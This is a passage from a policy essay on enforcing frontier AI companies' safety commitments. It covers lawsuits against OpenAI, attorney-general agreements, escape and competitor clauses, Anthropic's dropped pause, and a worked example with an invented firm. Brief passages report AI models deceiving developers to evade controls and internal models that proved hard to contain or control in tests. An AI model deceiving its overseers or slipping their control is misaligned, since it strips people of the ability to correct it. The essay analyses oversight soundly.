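The older laws offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

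SB 53 may also have fit the facts poorly. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm. OpenAI itself asked for a broader law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security.

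Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to users. Florida's complaint of June 2026 also names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Suing the chief executive matters more for deterrence than the size of the fine, because F in the earlier model is what the decision-makers personally lose, and a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders.

Attorneys general have mixed motives too. They are elected, and they choose which cases to bring. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but California is not an entirely independent enforcer while it depends on the industry's taxes.

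### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which removed its cap on profits, gave two attorneys general unusual bargaining power. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in this case all of humanity. OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California objected, then negotiated conditions under which they would not go to court.

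The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms Jennings obtained. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with much the same terms.

The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them through its Class N shares. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote on directors, except for some ordinary shares.

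**Safety decisions.** When making safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. The agreement promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which is stronger than a right to review them afterwards. The committee can halt a release even if the model is below every threshold in OpenAI's framework.

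OpenAI's nonprofit must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its own rights. The 21 days don't start until the notice is complete. The attorney general may hire experts to examine the change at the nonprofit's expense.

The committee's power to halt a release helps guard against changes to thresholds. If OpenAI raises a threshold, the framework may no longer require certain safeguards for a model, but the committee still can. However, the agreement does not require any notice of changes to the thresholds.

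The twenty-one days of notice also don't give Bonta a veto. He could use the time to go to court, but if he did nothing, the change would go ahead. The agreement requires advance notice of a change to the committee's authority but doesn't say how much. The contract that contains the committee's approval right is even less protected, since OpenAI only has to send the attorney general any material amendment promptly.

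The parties to that contract are the nonprofit and the company, whose boards had the same members in September 2026 except for Kolter, so nearly the same people would negotiate both sides of an amendment. To address this, the agreement with California requires, within a year, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI had not named one by September. The nonprofit has since added Paul Christiano. Even if he stays off the company's board, he might not satisfy a strict reading of the agreement, which refers to a "current" director.

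OpenAI and the attorney general can end the California agreement at any time by mutual written consent, without approval from a judge or any member of the public. A future attorney general who wanted OpenAI's jobs and taxes could release OpenAI from the agreement. Fried expects OpenAI might request this before a stock market listing. One of the agreement's terms already serves the state's economic interests by keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California. The nonprofit's board may also give up the Class N shares, though this would presumably count as a change of control and require notice.

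If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the California attorney general can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court, but the agreement sets no fine. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general made their consent depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who had opposed the restructuring, checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the terms. It could confirm compliance with only five, presumed it for eight more because it had no evidence either way, and called three potentially breached, including the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. The campaigners infer the possible breach of that rule from the Hugging Face attack, which shows poor safety decisions but not that directors made them for profit. A rule about what directors may consider is very hard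 to enforce, because they can nearly always give a reason that refers to the mission.

The committee seems to have used its power. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no resistance. This is some of the best public evidence that an oversight body has slowed a leading developer, though outsiders don't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it has its own staff.

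### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Kolter gave that testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. Musk argued that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026.

Donors are weak enforcers because the law generally leaves attorneys general to protect a charity's purpose, and a donor who wants to sue usually has to show that the gift came with definite conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined in 2025 to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so a victory would have helped his business. Somebody who can afford years of litigation against OpenAI is quite likely to be a rival, and a rival may want to harm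 the company more than to make it safe.

The trial was still useful because witnesses had to answer questions under oath, and former directors testified that Altman had misled them. In *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 civic groups, asked Bonta to reopen the restructuring because of the new evidence. Bonta cannot rewrite the agreement alone, but his promise not to object relied on OpenAI having told him the truth and left out nothing important. Evidence that it misinformed him could give him grounds to object.

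### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave many more people a right to sue it. US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in the document it uses to sell new shares, if a reasonable investor would have cared about them. Buyers of those shares do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who signed the document can also be personally liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care. To sue over later statements, investors must prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

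Investors have used these rules to enforce claims about safety. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had boasted of its safety record while breaking safety rules. The case settled for $265 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. An AI developer that falsely told investors it had tested a model as its policy required would risk a similar lawsuit.

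A listing also makes it easier to enforce the stated purpose of a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against that purpose only if they together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At a value of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is $30 billion, so the listing cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 15,000. A group of worried employees or a small foundation could now qualify. They would probably lose, however, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve, and owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

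Neither kind of suit works well against a self-interested change. Securities law punishes lying, and a company that openly raises a threshold has not lied. Investors must also show a loss. If the higher threshold lets the company release a profitable model early and the share price rises, investors have gained from the change. The public bears the risk but cannot sue under these rules.

### Why companies may promise less

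Liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove firm promises. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after violating its code of conduct, and shareholders sued because the company had publicized its high ethical standards. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that such a code expresses aspirations rather than facts. Given the Massey and Hewlett-Packard cases, a developer's lawyer could advise replacing "we tested every model" with "we aim to test thoroughly" to avoid liability. The Anthropic founders' "voluntary, revocable" pledges seem to reflect similar advice.

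A clearer example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code, which is narrower than the company's older *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer document lacks the older one's provision for stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside testers, whereas the older framework has OpenAI work with them. And it largely concerns models that OpenAI offers to others, though the older framework covers models in internal use.

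OpenAI still publishes both documents. But if only the newer one is its framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the older one does not breach that framework. A company that quietly ignored its voluntary policy could still violate SB 53's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban applies wherever the statement appears, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

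Legislators can limit this retreat by requiring a company's legal framework to include specific contents, as the EU's code does with its tiers of risk, or by forbidding the company to put less in that framework than in its public policy. The second rule might lead companies to weaken the public policy instead. Companies are less likely to weaken promises of advance notice and truthful reporting, because these burden them much less than a promise to halt.

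## Allowing exceptions without emptying the rule

A promise to halt is hard to keep partly because halting will sometimes be the wrong decision. In a real emergency, managers will probably break a rule that has no exceptions, but a rule doesn't restrain them if they can declare an exception whenever they like. The usual compromise is an *escape clause*, which suspends a rule in stated circumstances.

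### Putting a price on exceptions

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) considers a government that wants low inflation in the long run but always has a short-run reason to let prices rise faster, because this creates jobs. The government can hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. That banker resists the temptation to inflate in normal times but does too little in a deep recession. Lohmann proposes letting the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance.

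Suppose, with invented numbers, that overruling the banker is worth 3 to the government in an ordinary year, 6 in a mild recession and 20 in a depression. If overruling carried a penalty of 10, the government would do it only in a depression, whereas it would do it every year with a penalty of 2 and never with a penalty of 30.

In Lohmann's full model, the government never overrules the central banker. The banker foresees when the government would be willing to, and in those years gives way just enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile. So an oversight body that nobody has ever overruled may be independent, or it may be giving way just enough to keep managers from overruling it.

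In Lohmann's model, the government gains most from an exception when the public also needs one. This assumption fits an AI company less well, because its managers may gain most from an exception when a rival launches a popular product, which is not an emergency for anyone else. A fixed penalty deters exceptions that would benefit the managers only a little, but not those that would benefit them a lot, whether or not the exceptions are selfish.

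### When a plain minimum works best

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos asked in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) what to do when nobody else can check how badly someone needs an exception. They imagine a person who will have to divide her money between spending and saving. When the time comes, she will choose whatever makes this sum largest:

θ × (value of spending now) + β × (value of saving).

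Here θ is how urgently she will need to spend. She doesn't know it yet, and only she will ever observe it. Temptation makes β less than 1. Looking ahead, she would rather give saving its full weight, so she wants to rule out some choices in advance.

The best restriction always includes a minimum amount of saving. Whether she needs anything more depends on how quickly urgent needs become rare. If f(θ) is how common a need of size θ is, a minimum alone is best when, for all needs too small for the minimum to bind,

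θ f′(θ) / f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β) / (1 − β).

With β at 0.5, the right-hand side is −3, so a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 3% less common. With weaker temptation, such as a β of 0.8, the limit is about 6%. If needs become less common faster than this as they grow more urgent, she may do better by also banning some middling choices. She would then save more in many cases of moderate need but less in a few cases of greater need.

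For an AI developer, the minimum would be a set of safeguards that it never goes below, while it decides case by case whether to do more. Anthropic comes close to this with its promise to keep its safeguards against simpler biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. A fixed minimum will be wrong in some real emergencies. Under the theory, these errors are worth accepting because managers could call any tempting launch an emergency and nobody could prove otherwise.

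The case for allowing exceptions to a safety rule depends largely on whether somebody outside the company can check the evidence for them. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), Marina Halac and Pierre Yared showed that if checking takes few enough resources, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker acts freely within the limit but has to submit to a check to go beyond it.

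### Which exceptions closed again

Governments have long bound themselves with fiscal rules, which cap their deficits, debts or spending, but they often break them. Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce's 2020 database shows that EU countries met the EU's numerical rules in just over half of cases between 1998 and 2019. Wolf Heinrich Reuter examined 23 national rules in 11 EU countries in a 2015 paper and found compliance in about half of all years. Budgets still moved towards the limits after governments introduced them, so a rule that governments often break can have some effect. But governments that adopt such rules may already have intended to borrow less.

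In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, EU finance ministers opened the general escape clause in the EU's budget rules for the first time, with no expiry date. A year later, the European Commission announced that its main test for closing the clause would be whether economic output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output had recovered by the end of 2021, but in May 2022 the Commission recommended keeping the clause open through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. The clause stayed open for three years and nine months. Both emergencies were real, but the EU used the second to extend an exception it had made for the first. Under the EU's 2024 rules, the clause opens for one year, and each extension can last at most one more year.

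The debt brake in Germany's constitution has limited federal borrowing since 2009. Parliament can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the state's control, but it must adopt a plan for repaying the extra debt. It suspended the limit for each budget from 2020 to 2023. The government tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer, partly because the government had not shown how the spending related to the emergency, and partly because it wanted to use one year's emergency to borrow in later years. The ordinary limit applied again in 2024.

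The March 2025 change was very different. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the debt brake. After his party won the February election, he sought to exempt most defence spending from it and to create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and parties likely to oppose it had won more than a third of the seats in the new parliament. So the old parliament, which could legally sit until the new one met, passed it by 512 votes to 206 on March 18, a week before the new parliament's first session.

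Supporters argued that Europe could no longer rely on American protection, and they may well have been right. A rule delaying amendments until the next parliament had taken its seats would have stopped them. The episode shows a weakness in relying on a supermajority alone, because the people seeking the change could choose which members would vote on it.

The EU's suspension and Germany's emergency borrowing both left the original rule in place, so the limit returned when nobody renewed the exception. Germany's defence exemption, by contrast, is now part of the rule and has no end date, so ending it would take another two-thirds vote.

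### Clauses that depend on rivals

AI developers' exceptions mostly concern their competitors. A *competitor clause* is an escape clause or condition that depends on what rival developers do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an exception that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards against a danger if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

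Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said more loosely that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This wording doesn't mention competitors, but it works as a competitor clause because once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe.

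Anthropic's clause has changed with each major version of its policy. Under version 1.0, Anthropic envisioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, and only in consultation with governments. The version 2 clause, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, was broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own part in it, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

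Version 3 reverses the default, so Anthropic now promises to hold back only if its rivals' position meets certain conditions. An appendix sets out these conditions as three scenarios.

| What Anthropic must find | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
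| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic declared met in November 2026, so these promises are no longer hypothetical. But neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover.

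### Who decides what a rival has done

Each company decides for itself whether its exception applies. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its policy. Both companies know little about other developers' unreleased models or internal safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

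OpenAI's clause requires proof of what a rival is doing before the company can loosen its safeguards. Its ordinary rule stands if it cannot find out, so its managers have a reason to investigate rivals. Under Anthropic's clause, the company needs proof before it has to delay and may go ahead if it cannot find out, which gives its managers a reason not to look too closely.

When Anthropic cites rivals' behaviour to justify proceeding despite a high industry-wide risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, state how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This gives outsiders an explanation to check, but Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high.

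Two companies with such clauses can also lead each other to lower their safeguards. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that stop 90% of attempts at misuse. Each may lower its safeguards as long as they stop at least one percentage point more than its rival's. Neither publishes the details, and each underestimates the other's rate by five points.

| Step | Company acting | Its estimate of the rival's safeguards | New level of its own safeguards |
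|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 85% (really 90%) | 86% |
| 2 | A | 81% (really 86%) | 82% |
| 3 | B | 77% (really 82%) | 78% |
| 4 | A | 73% (really 78%) | 74% |

After four decisions made in good faith, A stops 74% of attempts and B stops 78%. If their estimates had been accurate, neither could have lowered its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival is therefore useful only if OpenAI can measure the rival's safeguards well.

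Even accurate measurement does not help if the clause depends on how much risk a company adds. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that would create a 10% chance of a disaster if released alone, but releasing both would raise the chance only to 10.5%, because an attacker who can use one gains little from the other. If A expects B to release its model, A calculates that its own release adds half a percentage point, and B does the same. Together they count only one percentage point of the 10.5% risk. If each expected the other to hold back, each would have to count the full 10 points. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy covered a rival that was only "about to pass" a threshold, so an expectation alone could have triggered the clause.

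### The argument over dropping the pause

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. It feared that careless developers would race ahead of one that had paused, but conceded that this had not yet happened. It could have kept the commitment and waited to see whether it ever needed the escape clause.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic and argued for the change, thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, some rivals would see an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thinks Anthropic would lose its influence over how others build AI and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise told Time that month that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

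Karnofsky also believes the commitment was distorting the company's judgement. The next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without slowing down drastically, possibly for years. Staff assessing a model therefore knew that an unwelcome finding could halt the company. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because that goal was within reach and many teams had to cooperate to meet it.

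This is a good argument against letting a company decide whether its own models have crossed a threshold. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause, because Anthropic could have relieved the same pressure by giving that decision to people outside the company.

Critics focus on the people who believed the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. thezvi quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing the conditions for a pause and had not claimed that they would never change.

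Habryka argues that the impression Anthropic's employees gave benefited the company by quieting critics and making work there more respectable. Karnofsky accepts that the complaint probably has some truth but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of such promises. Private conversations leave little evidence either way. The published text, however, clearly included both the commitment to pause and the company's right to change it.

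The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. thezvi credits the company with announcing the change openly instead of waiting until a model made it unavoidable. Neither wanted a pause merely because an old document required it. But they object that breaking a promise should have consequences for the company even when breaking it is right, because otherwise its next promise is less credible.

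thezvi expects that cost to fall on cooperation between developers and with governments, and concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also recalls that many people had earlier understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, counters that the new commitments still carry weight because outsiders can verify more of them. Habryka's answer is that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work by making them and then replacing them.

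Personal interests complicate the case for the change, as they would at any company. Kaplan is a founder and Karnofsky is married to another founder, Daniela Amodei, so both households had a lot to lose from a long pause. That is a reason to want someone without a stake to assess their argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Managers will not use an exception, however carefully drafted, if repealing the rule is easier. Anthropic never used its escape clause, which would have required a dangerous rival, a public admission of risk and a campaign for regulation. Rewriting the policy required only a board vote after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

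### "Pacing the frontier"

If a lone pause does little good, the alternative is for every leading developer to slow down together. Anthropic argued in a June 2026 post that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that rivals and governments would have to take part.

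In July, employees of several companies took up the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). A copy of the signatory list posted in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

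In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek worldwide coordination. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

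US competition law may prohibit a joint pause, which is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The legal site Lawfare warns that if a court treated the pause as a restriction on output, it would be illegal however good its purpose. The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed one design, in which a developer pauses certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause related work. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

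His second essay, in November, therefore focused on legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants the law, among other things, to require the 60-to-90-day wait he recommends before new models help build their successors, and to let the responsible agency extend it. Such a law would reduce the need for competitor clauses, at least among American companies, because managers could no longer argue that their domestic rivals were free to skip the wait.

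Anthropic also acted alone when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur reports that it did so to improve security and alignment, not because of any incident. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

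This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, since the company held back at a real cost though no rule required it to. In April, thezvi had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough to count. Anthropic chose the delay and can choose to end it, so outsiders cannot rely on the delay as they could on a binding rule.

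Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would realize this, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

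A more detailed plan may follow soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap sets January 15, 2027 as the date for a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

### What employees feared in November

Six days before Amodei's second essay appeared, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her about models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

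OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when it is costly. It cited its delayed training as an example.

Anonymous accounts cannot establish how common these fears are or how dangerous the models would be in use. But they reveal a likely weak point, because staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. If a safety rule covers only public releases, a company can keep using a model it considers too dangerous to release, even to build the next one, without invoking an exception. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company named a finding that would make it stop. In a race this close, each could also cite the other's unreleased models as a reason to continue.

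### Designing an exception

The table compares five features of four exceptions.

| Exception | Trigger | Judge | Expiry | Public reason | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU clause opened in 2020 | severe economic downturn | Commission and member governments | none at first | yes | none |
| Germany's emergency borrowing | disaster or unusual emergency | parliament, with review by a court | each budget year | yes | a repayment plan |
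| OpenAI's clause of 2025 | a rival's highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | none | yes | none beyond staying safer than the rival |
| Anthropic's clause in version 2 | a rival passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | none | yes | a campaign for regulation |

The trigger for an exception should be an event that outsiders can observe and that the company cannot bring about itself. "A rival has released a model above this threshold without this safeguard" is a much better trigger than "competitive conditions have changed". An expected release should not count, since two companies can each justify going ahead by predicting that the other will. A rival's decision to lower its safeguards should not count either if it was a response to the company lowering its own.

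Someone other than the managers should decide whether the event has happened. METR has worked inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI, so an organization like it could compare two companies' safeguards in confidence and report only whether one was weaker. That would prevent the downward spiral in the example of A and B, if both companies' confidentiality agreements allowed the comparison. If the outside assessor cannot get enough evidence, the ordinary rule should still apply.

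The exception should cover one named model and lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. The judge should be able to renew it only after finding that the original trigger still applies. A new emergency should require a new request, so that the company cannot use a second crisis to prolong an exception made for the first, as the EU did in 2022.

The company should publish its reasons before it acts, or within a few days afterward if publishing sooner would help an attacker. It should state which safeguard it is giving up, how much danger this adds in absolute terms, and what would let it return to the rule. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some of this, but they appear only every three to six months, so readers might learn of an exception only after it had ended.

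The cost is the hardest feature to set. An Anthropic founder who would gain $1 billion from an early launch would hardly notice a fine of a few million dollars, but a fine large enough to matter might deter the company from using the exception in a real emergency. Taking away the gain may work better. The company could give all the profit it earns from the model during the exception to a charity it does not control, and exclude that period when calculating bonuses. Managers could still release a model that the world urgently needed, but they would have much less reason to invent an emergency. They would still keep any rise in the value of their own shares, so the judge should not own shares in the company.

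## Testing a commitment before relying on it: a worked example

An investor, official or job applicant can test an AI company's safety promise before relying on it. The test takes a single safety threshold through seven steps, using public documents and some rough arithmetic. Published grades are less useful for this because they average many things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from watermarking to military use. A company could earn a good grade and still be free to drop the one promise that matters to the reader.

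1. Find the amendment rule. Check the company's charter as well as its safety framework, because the charter may decide who appoints the people named in the framework.
2. List every route to a looser threshold, including new tests, new readings of vague words and missed deadlines.
3. Name who gains from each route, and estimate how much.
4. Find who can block each route, and who can remove the blocker.
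5. Measure the notice period for each route, counting from the day outsiders can read the change.
6. Price the penalty by multiplying what the decision-makers would personally lose by the chance that they would lose it.
7. Read the exceptions, and note what triggers each one, who judges it and when it ends.

Reinterpretation is the easiest route to overlook because it may come without notice. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's narrower reading depended on whether the model could work alone for long periods, which the company said it had no definitive way to measure.

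Outsiders can also find it hard to identify who can block a release. One version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils involved in governance, but Stelling and colleagues found that the next version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. An outsider who cannot find anyone with that power should assume that no one has it, since a company that has granted a real veto has good reason to publish it.

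### An invented company

Larkfield is an invented AI company, and all its figures are invented too. It has a finished model that scores above its threshold for cyberattacks, and its managers would like to release the model before the promised safeguards are ready. An outsider who follows the seven steps finds this:

| Step | Finding at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Amendment rule | The board can raise a threshold with the consent of a three-member safety committee. The same rule covers tests, interpretations and changes to the rule itself. |
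| Routes | Managers can seek an amendment, or break the rule by quietly scoring the model below the threshold. |
| Who gains | Immediate release is worth $100 million to the managers. The advantage fades evenly to nothing over 120 days. |
| Blocker | The committee would approve about half of such requests. The board can replace its members. |
| Notice | 90 days from publication. |
| Penalty | Managers forfeit three years' share awards, worth $200 million, if an outside reviewer reports a breach. The chance of this is one in five. |
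| Exceptions | The threshold lapses if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. The chief executive decides whether this has happened, and the exception has no end date. |

Seeking an amendment would also cost the managers about $15 million in concessions and bad publicity. For now, suppose no rival has released such a model, so the exception does not apply.

In the two-route model from the opening section, the developer can either amend the rule or break it. After a 90-day delay, $25 million of the $100 million advantage remains. With a one-in-two chance of approval, the expected value of seeking an amendment is $12.5 million, which is less than the $15 million cost of asking, so amending is not worthwhile.

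Breaking the commitment yields the full $100 million. The expected penalty is a fifth of $200 million, or $40 million, so the managers can expect a net gain of $60 million. Larkfield's amendment rule is quite strict, but the managers don't need to use it because they can profit by breaking the commitment instead.

### Changing one number at a time

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analyzed lawbreaking by weighing the gain against the expected penalty. The same comparison lets an outsider see which part of a commitment is weak. Each row below changes one of Larkfield's numbers and keeps the others the same.

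| Change | Net result of amending | Net result of breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.5 million | +$60 million |
| Delay of 30 days instead of 90 | +$22.5 million | +$60 million |
| 80% chance of approval instead of 50% | +$5 million | +$60 million |
| 60% chance of a penalty instead of 20% | −$2.5 million | −$20 million |
| Penalty of $600 million instead of $200 million | −$2.5 million | −$20 million |

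Amending the rule becomes profitable if the delay falls below 84 days or the chance of approval rises above 60%. The board could raise the chance of approval that far by replacing one sceptical committee member with a friendlier one, so the outsider has to ask who can remove the people able to block an amendment. Only more reliable detection or a larger penalty would stop the managers from breaking the rule. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of a penalty would have to reach 50%, or the penalty $500 million.

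To estimate the chance of detection, the outsider should find out what the reviewer can see. Homewood, Williams and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025): documents about how a company governs itself, records of its procedures, evidence of what staff actually do, and technical material such as code and monitoring systems. A reviewer who saw only Larkfield's organization chart would not notice that someone had scored a model too low. Interviews can help, because employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

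The reviewer must also be free to report what the evidence shows. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Governments can also raise the chance of detection. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have independent auditors check each year whether they follow their frameworks, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state's attorney general will receive the full reports. California relies more on companies' own disclosures, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state still needs to strengthen how it checks them.

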